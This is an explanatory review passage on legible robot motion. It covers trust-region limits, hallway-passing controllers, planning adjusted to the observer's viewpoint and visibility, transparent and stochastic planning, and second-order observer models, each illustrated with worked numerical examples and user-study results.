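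In the bottle example, each bottle has a weight of exp(−excess), which is 1 for a perfectly efficient path and falls as the detour grows. Suppose "neither" has a weight of 0.1 whatever the hand does. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new posteriors.

| Halfway point | Weight of B | Weight of A | Weight of "neither" | Posterior for B, two goals | Posterior for B, with "neither" | Posterior for "neither" |
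|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight reach | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| (4, 2) | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The moderate swing is still clearer than the straight reach, but on the wide swing the posterior for B falls to 0.16. Both bottles have become so improbable that "neither" has most of the probability.

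The cost of the movement so far no longer cancels, because "neither" has no such cost. The observer's inference now depends on whether the hand came directly or circled a jug on the way.

The new hypothesis also limits exaggeration without a separate rule. If the hand passes the halfway point at a height of 2, the posterior for B is highest when the hand is about 1.6 units to the right. Beyond about 2.6 units, the swing is less clear than the straight reach. Both distances depend on the weight given to "neither", which is a guess here. With a weight of 0.01, the best point moves out to about 2.5 units. A robot would therefore need to know how readily its observer would believe the robot has some other purpose.

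By contrast, an observer who thinks the robot is malfunctioning may still believe that it is reaching for one of the bottles, but no longer expect it to move efficiently. In the formula, this means a lower λ. If the observer reduces λ to a quarter of its value after seeing the wide swing, the two-goal posterior for B drops from 0.86 to 0.61, about as low as on the straight reach.

Robots have the same problem when they are the observers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) is about robots that infer what a person wants from demonstrations or from pushes on the robot's arm. The robot considers a limited set of cost functions, and the person's preferences may match none of them, which the paper calls "objective space misspecification". The robot's model of the person also contains a number like λ, which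 sets how closely the robot expects the person's actions to follow the assumed cost.

A "neither" hypothesis keeps the modeled observer from becoming confident in one bad explanation merely because another is worse. It gives the observer no information about what the robot is doing, and gives the robot none about what the observer suspects.

### A limit on the expected cost

Dragan and Srinivasa chose a simpler remedy in 2013. They kept the two-goal model but allowed the robot to use it only for paths that the observer would not find too surprising. The robot solves the problem

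maximise Legibility(path), subject to C(path) ≤ β

where β is the highest expected cost that the path may have. The paths within this limit form the trust region, in which the robot takes its model of the observer to hold.

While the path's cost is below β, the planner improves the path step by step as before. Once the cost reaches β, the planner removes the part of each step that would increase the cost and keeps the part that raises legibility at the same cost. The planner treats the cost as changing linearly, which is slightly inaccurate, so it also corrects the path to bring its cost back to β.

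When a path reaches the cost limit β, the limit has the same effect as subtracting a penalty for cost from the legibility score, with the penalty set so that the path's cost equals β. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that planners differ in how they balance legibility against efficiency. A designer could also fix the penalty in advance, but would then have to choose its size instead of β.

On the grid, a path-length limit of 5 units would let the hand swing out to about (1.9, 2) at the halfway point, where the two-goal posterior is 0.79. The wide swing through (4, 2) would far exceed the limit.

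Dragan explains the limit as an indirect way to keep the "something else" hypothesis from becoming too probable. In the example, if the whole path to B can be at most 5 units long and the direct path is 4.12, the excess for B is never more than 0.88, so B's weight is always at least 0.41. If "neither" has a weight of 0.1, its posterior can never rise above about 0.2.

### Seven limits tested with people

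Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region with the point robot and two goals. They computed the best path for seven values of β, measured in squared speed. The lowest value allowed no exaggeration, and the others doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable samples. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident of the goal. The scoring again rewarded early correct guesses.

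Legibility was predicted to increase as the limit rose, and then fall when the path became too strange. The first prediction held. Every limit from 20 upwards produced a path significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the limit, β, explained about a fifth of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the study with three characters. The average score was highest at a limit of 40.

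The second prediction failed in this test. Above 40, the average stopped rising but did not fall significantly, even at 320. The extra detour would not help, but by this measure it would not confuse people either.

Dragan and Srinivasa then looked at when people stopped the videos. With the highest limits, most people either guessed the goal near the beginning or waited until the end. The score could not show whether the middle of the path was confusing, because people who were unsure could wait for the dot to arrive.

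The bottle example with "neither" behaves in much the same way, with the wide swing signaling B more clearly at first and becoming confusing later. An eighth of the way through the movement, the posterior for B is 0.57 on the wide swing and 0.49 on the straight reach. By the halfway point, it has fallen to 0.16 on the wide swing and risen to 0.57 on the straight reach.

The example differs from the people in the experiment at the end of the movement. People accept that a robot wanted a bottle when it takes one, but the example's posterior for B is still 0.16 when the hand touches B, because the detour is as wasteful as before and the weight of "neither" is constant. A better version of "neither" would have to make it unlikely that a robot with no interest in the bottles ends up exactly at one of them.

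In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa no longer let viewers choose when to answer. They showed the first half of a path made with no exaggeration, with a limit of 40, or with a limit of 320. They then asked viewers to guess the goal, rate their confidence from 1 to 7, and say how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal.

This time, the expected decline appeared. People guessed correctly more often and with more confidence when the limit was 40 than at either extreme, and the overall effect of the limit on confidence was statistically significant. They also believed much more strongly at 320 than at 40 that the robot was going for neither goal. Asking about "neither" may have suggested the idea, but everyone answered the same question, so this cannot explain the difference between the two paths.

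The follow-up is good evidence that people consider explanations the two-goal model leaves out. It also shows that the first test did not reveal the problem because people could wait to see more of the motion before answering. Someone who works beside a robot and has to decide halfway through its reach can't wait until the hand arrives. The evidence for any particular limit is weaker. Dragan and Srinivasa report no significant differences between limits of 20 and above in the main test, and the follow-up compared only 40 with the two extremes. Both studies used one scene with a moving dot.

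### What the limit leaves unrepaired

The trust region only keeps the robot away from very unpredictable motion. Dragan and Srinivasa wrote in 2013 that it does not fix the model itself, since it does not describe what people infer when they see such motion. If the robot has already moved strangely, for example to avoid a falling cup, the model still assumes that the person is only deciding which bottle the robot is reaching for.

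Dragan adds that the limit only approximates reasoning about a "something else" hypothesis. Even exact reasoning would need a value for how probable people initially consider the listed goals, and somebody would have to tune or learn that value, as with β. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the robot could learn β from its user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is. They also think a human character would need a tighter limit than a robot, because people became less confident when the human moved a little oddly.

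The limit also depends on the assumed cost. Squared speed works well for a dot on a screen because people expect the dot to move in a straight line. For a robot arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa applied the same cost to the joint angles and got a reasonable-looking swing. They urged caution about this result because they did not know how people expect such an arm to move. The most direct movement of the joints can look roundabout to a person, especially if the arm does not resemble a human one.

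The robot uses the same cost C to predict what people will infer and to measure how surprising a path is, so a wrong C weakens the trust region as well as the posterior. HERB's straight reach was close to the lowest-cost path under C, so even a very strict limit would have allowed it, although many people had expected HERB to come from the right.

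## When people need to know something other than the destination

The person across the table wants to know which bottle the robot will take, and the robot can show them by swinging its hand to the right. Now suppose a wheeled robot is coming down a narrow hallway toward someone walking the other way. That person can already see that it is heading for the far end. They need to know which side it will pass them on, and making its destination clearer doesn't help with that.

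The robot's candidate goals are wrong here because the person is choosing between possibilities other than destinations. This can happen even when the robot lists every destination and correctly calculates what the person believes about them, so it is a different mistake from leaving a glass off the list or ignoring the person's suspicion that the robot wants neither bottle.

The formula from the bottle example shows how little the robot can gain. Suppose the robot has just left one end of the five-metre hallway, and the two ends are the candidate goals. One unit of cost is again ten centimetres. After the robot rolls 20 centimetres straight ahead, the posterior for the far end is 0.98, and after a metre it is practically 1.

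The candidates could instead be two points at the far end, one 50 centimetres to the left of the middle and one 50 centimetres to the right. After the same metre straight ahead, the posterior for the right side is still 0.50. If the robot covers that metre at an angle and ends up 40 centimetres to the right, the posterior rises to 0.72.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that legible and predictable motion coincide whenever a robot with any other goal would be very unlikely to take the efficient path to the true goal. A hallway meets this condition if the goals are its two ends, so the straight path is already the most legible one.

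### Customers and pedestrians

A robot should signal its destination to people who are waiting for it. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) simulated a restaurant delivery robot whose candidate goals were the people it might be serving. They showed 132 people videos of the robot's approach and asked which person it was moving towards. People answered correctly more often with the legible path than with the ordinary one in the first and second quarters of the journey but not in the third, presumably because the ordinary path had also made the answer fairly clear by then.

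A waiter who meets the same robot between the tables needs to know how it will avoid a collision, not which table it is serving. *Social Momentum* (2018) introduced a planner that signals this to people nearby. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) uses three candidate goals: passing on the left, passing on the right and colliding. It defines each as a segment of a line that moves with the other person, and explicitly excludes the robot's own destination from the candidates.

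Their robot also stops signalling once the answer is clear. It favours legible motion when the posteriors for left and right are close, and predictable motion when they are far apart. Bastarache and colleagues tested this only in simulation. In encounters where the two paths would have missed each other anyway, their robot travelled an average of 9 centimetres further than a straight line, compared with 14 for Social Momentum.

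### Five controllers in one hallway

Goyal and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal in real encounters. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers and recruited 45 people, whose average age was 22, from a university. The participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot, the Stretch 2, always travelled in the opposite direction, so they met head-on at every crossing. Each participant crossed the hallway six times with each of five controllers (programs that steer the robot).

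All the controllers plan in the same way. Twenty times a second, the robot samples 250 possible movements for the next three seconds and scores them for safety and efficiency, assuming that the person will keep walking at their current velocity. Four of the controllers add a score for legibility. In three of those, the score is the posterior for the intended goal g, with more weight on the earlier moments:

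P(g | path so far) = exp(−C(path, g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, g′)/λ)

C(path, g) is the cost of reaching g given the path so far, based on straight-line distance, and the sum runs over all the candidate goals g′. The number λ represents the observer's inattention. A larger value makes the observer less certain, which is the opposite of how Dragan's λ works.

The controllers differ in what they signal:

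- The destination controller takes the two ends of the hallway as its candidates and signals the one it is heading for.
- The fixed-side controller has one candidate to the left of the hallway's end and one to the right. Goyal and colleagues assigned the side at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- The adaptive-side controller has the same two candidates but chooses between them as it goes. It applies the formula to the person's movement to infer which side they prefer, and takes the other.
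- Social Momentum rewards movements that strengthen whichever way of passing is already emerging.
- The last controller has no legibility score and only tries to reach its end of the hallway safely and efficiently.

Social Momentum uses the angular momentum of the pair rather than calculating a posterior. Angular momentum measures how strongly the robot and the person are circling each other. Seen from above, they turn anticlockwise about the point between them if both keep to their own right, and clockwise if both keep left. When they are heading straight at each other, the angular momentum is zero, and any step to the side starts a rotation that the robot can reinforce.

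Goyal and colleagues tuned each controller separately, so the candidate goals may not explain every difference between the controllers. This matters most for Social Momentum, whose reward has a different form.

### Worse than no signal

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale. Goyal and colleagues also measured how early each conflict was resolved. At every moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. The conflict counted as resolved once this predicted distance rose above 80 centimetres and stayed there, and the score was the time from then until the two were actually closest. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing each change in its velocity with what would have happened without it.

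| Controller | Competence | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| No legibility score | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

At the average speeds of the robot and the participants, 1.63 seconds corresponds to a gap of more than two metres, and 0.08 seconds to about 12 centimetres. So with the destination controller, the robot and the participant were almost level before they had comfortable clearance.

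The robot that signalled its destination had the lowest average rating for competence, but neither its competence rating nor its timing differed statistically significantly from those of the robot with no legibility score. Participants already knew that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, as it did on every crossing, so a clearer signal of its destination gave them no new information.

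Judging by the last column, the signal also seems to have done some harm. The destination controller took a significantly smaller share of the avoidance than the controller with no legibility score, probably because its score rewards heading straight for the end of the hallway, which pulls the robot back to the centre line when it should be making room. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and "took the same path I was moving". They also reported more mental and physical demand than with Social Momentum or the adaptive-side controller, and they walked least smoothly, with the highest average acceleration of all five conditions.

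Lichtenthäler and Kirsch advised robots to drive as straight towards the goal as possible. When a robot and a person meet head-on, this makes the robot's destination clear, but the person still has to guess what the robot will do on the way there.

Participants' direct ratings of legibility fit less well with the other results. Goyal and colleagues asked them to rate the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five controllers. The wording may explain this, since "where the robot wants to go" could easily mean the end of the hallway, which was obvious every time. If so, the questionnaire had the same flaw as the destination controller, which was to focus on the destination instead of the passing side. Even so, the participants' own reports don't show that they understood the passing side any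 sooner.

The evidence for earlier understanding comes from the timing measure, which Goyal and colleagues added after the direct question showed no difference. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The order of the controllers stayed the same when they moved the 80-centimetre threshold anywhere between 60 centimetres and a metre.

### Letting the person choose the side

A robot reaching for the bottle on the right has a fixed goal, so an observer who expects it to take the one on the left is wrong. But when a robot and a person are passing each other, the robot can usually change sides easily. If the person interprets a slight drift as an invitation to pass on the left, the robot can move over to make that interpretation correct.

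The fixed-side controller could not adapt to the person. It resolved conflicts about as early as the adaptive-side controller, but participants rated it 0.6 points less competent, felt less comfortable with it and thought a collision was more likely. One said it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Adaptation therefore seems to have made the robot's choice of side more welcome without making it clearer. Even a clearly signalled choice can be unwelcome if the robot takes the side the person wanted.

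Adapting also helps the robot cope with errors in its observer model. The person across the table gives little sign of which bottle they expect the robot to take, but a pedestrian who misreads the robot starts walking the wrong way. The adaptive-side controller and Social Momentum both respond to that movement. Bastarache and colleagues' robot does something similar by continually switching its intended side to whichever its recent path has made most likely.

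When a robot and a person both adapt, they can block each other, just as two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step the same way, then both correct themselves and block each other again. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) presents a controller that is guaranteed to break such deadlocks, even when the robot has no reason to prefer either side. The controller commits quickly and needs no model of human behaviour. In experiments with people, a robot with a bias toward one side still passed reliably when the person chose against that bias. For this task, a robot can therefore manage without much of an observer model, as long as it commits early and can still give way.

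### A clear signal or a clear path

A robot that moves to the right to show it will pass on the right also leaves the left half of the hallway free. Goyal and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether people walked more smoothly because they understood the robot sooner or because it was no longer in front of them.

Their timing measure doesn't distinguish between these. The predicted distance depends on the velocities of both the robot and the person, so it rises when the robot steps aside even if the person has noticed nothing. The controllers that resolved conflicts earliest were broadly the ones that did most of the avoiding. Some participants' complaints were also about obstruction. One wrote that the robot with no legibility score was "almost always in my way".

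The experiment does make a third explanation less likely, that the side-signalling robots merely followed the local habit of passing on a particular side. Such a habit existed, as 69% of all encounters ended on the same side, but the formula has no priors and so does not account for it. People mostly set the side themselves with the destination controller and the one with no legibility score, and 81% and 76% of those encounters, respectively, followed the habit. With the fixed-side controller, whose side was random, only about half did, yet conflicts still ended earlier and people walked more smoothly. So following the habit was not enough, and moving aside early helped even when the robot broke it.

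A robot would have to give the signal by some other means, while keeping its path the same, to separate the signal from the cleared path. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues tried something close to this by showing 166 people videos of a four-legged robot meeting someone in a hallway. In the full version, the robot kept right, moved slowly and pointed its arm where it was about to go. Each of the other three videos left out one of these behaviors. Viewers' rankings depended most on whether the robot kept right.

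This suggests that people care more about where a robot moves than about whether it announces its path. But pointing is a different signal from motion, and the viewers were not in the robot's way. Keeping right also followed convention and left more room than the robot's ordinary path down the middle of the hallway, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### People who are listening to something else

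Pedestrians are often on the phone or talking to someone, and the parameter λ is meant to account for this. Suppose the robot's movement has made the left side one unit of cost worse than the right. The posterior for the right side is then 0.88 with a λ of 0.5, 0.73 with a λ of 1, and 0.55 with a λ of 5.

Raising this λ has the same effect as lowering Dragan's λ to model an observer who expects the robot to be erratic. A person who watches closely but thinks the robot is clumsy can therefore have the same λ as a person who trusts it but is reading a message. With a single λ, inattention is also constant throughout the encounter, although someone who looks up from a phone may go from noticing nothing to noticing everything.

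Under this formula, when λ is large, even a big step to the side barely changes the posterior, so a robot that weighs legibility against efficiency may calculate that signalling to a distracted person is not worth the detour. Goyal and colleagues, however, expected distracted people to benefit more from legible motion, because they would need vivid cues.

They tested this in a second study with 45 new participants, who did the same sticker task while listening to an audio passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller or the controller with no legibility score. The audio task did distract participants, who rated the mental demand at 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the first study, and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

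Distracted people gave all three controllers similar ratings, whereas people in the first study had found Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller more competent than the robot with no legibility score. But distracted people still moved differently depending on the controller. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds with no legibility score, and all these differences were significant. People also changed speed less abruptly when walking beside Social Momentum than beside the robot with no legibility score.

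Goyal and colleagues found no evidence in their main analysis that distraction changed the effect of any controller on any measure, so the prediction that it would increase the benefit failed. In the exploratory timing data, Social Momentum's lead over the robot with no legibility score was 1.35 seconds in the first study and 1.54 in the second.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to motion at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends. That would explain why the robot's behaviour affected their walking but not their opinions. If the robot simply cleared their path, that would explain the result just as well, without their having to infer anything. The robot did change speed more abruptly around distracted people, which may mean it was doing more to get out of their way.

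Neither explanation is a test of λ itself. Goyal and colleagues leave it to future work to try different values of λ and to estimate it during an encounter. Their robot never moved faster than 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the participants' walking speed, and they think this probably let people concentrate on the phone without fear of a collision.

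## When people see less than the robot assumes, or understand the task differently

A distracted pedestrian can miss a signal from a robot in plain view. An attentive person can also miss it if a pillar hides the robot at that moment, or if the robot moves in a direction that is hard to see from where the person sits. The formula from the bottle example doesn't account for these limits on the observer's view, because it uses the robot's true position at every moment, as though the observer could see the robot from everywhere at once.

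### The swing seen from the side

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) takes into account where the observer is. A person across the table easily sees the robot's hand swing to the right, but a person beside the robot barely notices it because they are looking almost along the line of the swing.

They kept the formula and changed the path that goes into it. The robot works out where each point of its path and each bottle would appear in a flat picture taken from the person's position. It then applies the expected cost C to the path in that picture, so the modeled observer expects the hand to look efficient from that position. The rest of the method, including the gradient ascent, stays the same.

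Seen from the side and slightly above, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the picture. If the robot is reaching for that bottle, it therefore does best to exaggerate its motion upward.

The two-bottle grid shows the size of the effect. Suppose the observer sits to the left of the robot and looks across the table, down at an angle of 22 degrees, so the right bottle, B, is farther away. The table below compares the hand's position at the halfway point of three reaches. It doesn't account for distant things looking smaller.

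| Halfway point | Length of whole reach | Posterior for B, observer who sees everything | Posterior for B, observer at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight reach | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 cm further right | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 10 cm higher | 4.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

A robot that ignored the viewpoint would choose the swing and calculate 0.76, but the person at the side would have reached only 0.55. Lifting the hand takes about as much effort as the swing. It doesn't help an observer who sees everything, but it is the best of the three options for the person at the side.

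Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the idea online with a moving dot filmed from the side. They stopped the 22-second video after 6, 12 and 18 seconds, each time asking viewers to guess the goal and rate their confidence. The path made for the side view scored significantly higher than a path of equal trajectory cost and duration made for an observer who sees everything (196 usable samples, p = 0.04).

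But both scores fell at the last stop, when the dot was coming down toward its goal. Several viewers wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals". As the dot rose, it had looked as if it was moving away from the viewers, so when it descended, it looked as if it was coming back. The legibility formula does not account for apparent changes of goal, so the planner could not predict this effect. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot could move to a point above its goal and then go straight down.

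They also tried a simulated arm with seven joints, seen from two angles. Viewers identified the goal 20% of the time with the ordinary legible path and 44% of the time with the path made for their viewpoint. This is a large improvement, but the scenes in the paper have two bottles, so both results are below the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary legible path apparently led most people to choose the wrong bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that from some viewpoints an arm's path alone may not be enough to show its goal, and that the robot may also have to move its head and torso. The problem may be less severe for people in the same room as a robot, because they have depth cues that a video lacks.

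### Out of sight

When something hides the hand completely, the observer in Nikolaidis and colleagues' model has to guess where it is. The observer remembers where the hand disappeared, knows how much time has passed, and spreads their belief over the places the hand could have reached by moving efficiently. The hand's actual path behind the obstacle doesn't affect this guess. It also doesn't affect what the observer infers about the goal once the hand reappears, because the cost of the movement so far cancels out of the posterior and the observer can judge the goal from the hand's new position.

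The robot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its motion where nobody can see it. The planner makes the hidden stretch nearly straight, and the efficiency it gains there allows a wider swing where the hand is visible.

In the test of this model, a dot passed behind a grey area with a small window in it. The planner that accounted for the grey area sent the dot past the window, while the planner that ignored it sent the dot wide of the window. Overall, the 94 participants understood the path past the window significantly better. The difference was greatest at the 12-second stop and had almost disappeared once the dot was back in view, as the model predicted. With a real arm, people may know more than the model assumes. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that the angle of the robot's base and the noise of its motors can reveal the position of a hidden hand.

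### Five seats at one table

A customer in a restaurant may have their back to most of the robot's route. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), therefore gave every point in the room a visibility, which is 1 in the centre of the customer's gaze and falls steadily to 0 at 60 degrees to either side. The legibility score is the average, over the journey, of the posterior probability of the true goal multiplied by the visibility of the robot's position. Visibility replaces the weight f, which favoured early signals whether or not anyone could see them.

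Taylor and colleagues also made the posterior depend only on where the robot is now, since the customer may have missed how it got there. This gives the same value as the original formula.

Three hundred people watched simulated videos showing the view from five seats, A to E, around one table. The robot was heading for either that table or another one, and viewers moved a slider to show which they thought it was. Each destination had one path tailored to each seat and one made for an observer who sees everything.

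Tailoring helped the people with the worst views. From seat A, the ordinary legible path was in view for 25% of the journey and the tailored one for about 44%. With the tailored path, viewers there were right about the goal for longer before the robot arrived. Viewers in seat B also benefited, as did those in seat C when the robot was coming to their own table. The tailored paths did not help viewers in seats D and E, who could see more of the room. When the robot was coming to seat D's table, tailoring raised its time in view from 41% to 100% without making the goal clearer. Viewers there could already see the beginning of the ordinary path, which may have been enough to infer the goal.

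The tailored paths could also make viewers unsure again after they had made up their minds. When the robot was coming to their table, this happened to viewers in seat B an average of 0.81 times per video, compared with 0.38 on the ordinary path. For viewers in seat A, these moments clustered just after a sharp turn, although the robot was always closer to their table than to the other. Taylor and colleagues suspect that people judge a moving robot more by its heading than by the efficiency of its route. When they asked people how they had decided, 158 mentioned the direction of movement and 63 mentioned the robot's distance from the tables. If so, a planner can have an accurate model of what a customer sees and still be wrong about how the customer interprets it.

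Each of these paths was planned for one person, but a restaurant has many people watching. When the robot was going to the other table, people often understood a path planned for a neighbour less well than their own. Of two neighbours sitting equally far from the person the path was planned for, the one on the right consistently understood it better, probably because that seat had more of the room in view. A planner therefore cannot predict how a path will look to neighbours from their distance to that person alone. Taylor and colleagues did not find a good way to combine the views. Adding up the scores can produce a path that is unclear to the people who see least, and favouring those people can make the path worse for everyone else. Yammanuru and colleagues do plan for several overlapping fields of view at once, even when the robot's goal is meant to stay unclear to some observers.

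### Plans made of separate actions

Much of what robots do is better described as a list of actions than as a path. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can build either a chair or a table. A chair needs legs, a seat and a back, and a table needs legs and a surface. If the robot is building a chair and fetches the legs first, a person watching can't tell which it will be. Fetching the seat first would show that it's a chair without making the plan any longer.

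*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) describes *transparent planning*, in which a robot can postpone its task for as long as that helps it communicate its goal. The robot assumes a "stereotype" of the observer, which consists of a particular program for inferring goals and a set of prior probabilities. It then looks for actions that bring the stereotype's belief in its goal close to certainty and keep it there. In the workshop, such a robot might fetch the seat, put it down and pick it up again in case the observer still had doubts.

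MacNally and colleagues also tested their planner when its stereotype of the observer was wrong. The planner assumed an observer that judges how efficient the robot's actions would be for each goal. They ran it with two observer programs, one that matched this assumption and one that looked for "landmarks", the steps that any plan for a goal must include. In a set of intrusion-detection tasks, the planner needed 0.77 times as many steps as an ordinary planner to convince the expected observer, but 1.92 times as many to convince the landmark observer. With the landmark observer, it was slower than the ordinary planner in four of the nine kinds of task and about level in the other five.

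The workshop example suggests why. Picking up the seat a second time may persuade someone who considers the effort behind the robot's actions, but it shows nothing new to a person who is checking off the parts of a chair. That person would learn more if the robot fetched the legs, but a transparent planner avoids doing so because a table needs legs too.

MacNally and colleagues tested only actions whose outcomes were certain, but a real gripper sometimes drops things. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, used a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose results are partly random. In their legible version, the state includes both where everything is and what the observer is assumed to believe, and the reward rises as that belief approaches certainty about the true goal. The best action therefore depends on what the observer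 is assumed to believe already, so if the robot drops the seat on the way, it can reconsider whether the observer still needs a hint.

The reward for legibility doesn't include how well the robot does the task, so Miura and Zilberstein warn that the most legible behaviour can be arbitrarily bad at it. In their driving example, a car speeds up before an intersection to show that it will not yield. If it maximises only legibility, it may not stop even when the car ahead slows down. They therefore allow an action only if its expected long-run reward is within a fixed amount, δ, of the best available. This limit has the same purpose as the trust region, but it applies to each decision rather than to the whole plan.

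*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) introduces a version that needs less computation, and *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret such behaviour better.

In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein later generalised the model to allow any rule for updating the observer's belief. The robot still assumes what the observer believes, and the observer still sees everything that happens.

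Kulkarni and colleagues do allow the observer to miss things. In their *controlled observability* problem, each action produces an observation, and several actions can produce the same one. The observer keeps a list of every situation that fits the observations so far, and the robot looks for a plan that ends with at most j candidate goals on the list.

If a sensor shows the observer which kind of part the robot is holding, the observer can rule out the table when the robot picks up the seat. If the sensor shows only that the robot is holding something, the observer can't tell the seat from the legs and has to wait for a third part to rule out a two-part table. This definition concerns only the end of the plan, so it does not by itself reward the robot for fetching the seat early.

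### Legible in whose model?

Kulkarni and colleagues assume an observer who may see little but knows everything about the task except the robot's goal. People who watch robots often know less or believe something different. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a plan has to be legible in the observer's model of the robot, and that legibility in the robot's own model may not be enough.

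Their argument uses second-order theory of mind. An observer who thinks that the robot is building a chair has a first-order theory of mind, a belief about what the robot wants. The robot needs a second-order one, a model of what the observer believes about it. Persiani and Hellström represent this as a transformation, T, with two steps:

T: robot's model of the task → observer's model of the task → observer's model of the robot

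T rewrites the robot's actions, starting situation and goals in the terms the observer would use. The robot then calculates what the observer will infer from the rewritten plan.

The inference itself depends on an efficiency ratio:

R(actions, goal) = cost of the cheapest plan for the goal / cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed actions

R is 1 if the actions could belong to a best plan for that goal, and it falls toward 0 as they become more wasteful. The probability of the actions under each goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a small τ means the observer expects the robot to be very efficient. Since R is a ratio, doubling every cost leaves it unchanged, but the same doubling would change the posterior in the bottle formula.

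In the workshop, suppose each part takes one trip, with all the legs in one load. If the robot fetches the seat first, R is 3/3 = 1 for the chair. A table normally takes two trips but would now take three, so its R is 2/3. With equal priors and τ set to 0.2, the posterior for the chair is 0.84.

Now suppose the observer believes the seat could also be used as the surface of a low table. The robot knows it couldn't, because the screw holes are in the wrong places. In the observer's model, a table made from the seat still takes only two trips, so R is 1 for both goals.

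| First part fetched | Posterior for the chair in the robot's own model | Posterior for the chair in the observer's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seat | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Back | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A robot that used its own model would treat the seat and the back as equally clear and take whichever was nearer. If it took the seat, it would calculate 0.84 even though the observer had learned nothing. A robot that applied T first would take the back.

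In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that are not on the commander's map. It generates many plans for reaching its goal in the real building and scores each by how legible it would be on the commander's map. It then subtracts a penalty for the effort the plan would actually take. The route with the highest score keeps away from other rooms that the commander might think are the robot's goal, even though this takes it over some of the obstacles.

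Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard sets of planning problems, with simulated observers who missed up to 80% of the robot's actions and their details. The effects varied widely. In the logistics problems, when the observer missed nothing and plans carried no penalty for cost, the most legible plan scored 3.1 times as high as the lowest-cost plan and was 3.2 times as long. When the observer missed 80%, it scored only 1.15 times as high and was still 1.4 times as long. In the intrusion-detection problems, legible planning didn't raise the score when the observer missed nothing, but raised it by about 16% when the observer missed 80%. They conclude that the benefit is hard to predict.

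These simulated observers knew less than the robot, but none held a false belief like the one about the seat. No people took part, and the efficiency ratio has not yet been tested against human judgement.

### When the two models are too far apart

The method assumes that every plan in the robot's model has exactly one valid description in the observer's model. This assumption holds for the commander, because erasing obstacles from a map leaves every route on it possible. It would fail if the commander's map showed a solid wall where the robot had found a doorway. The robot's route through the doorway would then be impossible on that map, and the modeled commander would have no valid plan from which to infer a goal.

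Persiani and Hellström set such cases aside and say that the robot may have to explain itself. This is usually called *model reconciliation*. The robot tells the person something that changes their model until its plan makes sense in it, instead of fitting the plan to the model they already have. The scout could report the doorway, and the workshop robot could mention the screw holes. Persiani (2022), in *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves the usual road to avoid a traffic jam. Its passenger can't know about the jam, so the car should tell them before it turns.

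Conforming to people's expectations can force a robot into a worse plan, and explaining a plan takes up their attention. MacNally and colleagues point out that a supervisor could not follow a whole team of robots if each of them announced its intentions aloud. In *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, Chakrabroti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018) therefore combine both options in a single planning process, so that a search robot can compare a plan its supervisor already expects with a better one that needs explaining.

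However, model reconciliation solves a slightly different problem from legibility. It shows a person why the robot's plan is sensible, which doesn't always reveal its goal. Once the observer knows about the screw holes, fetching the seat indicates a chair, but fetching the legs first is still a sensible way to begin either piece of furniture.

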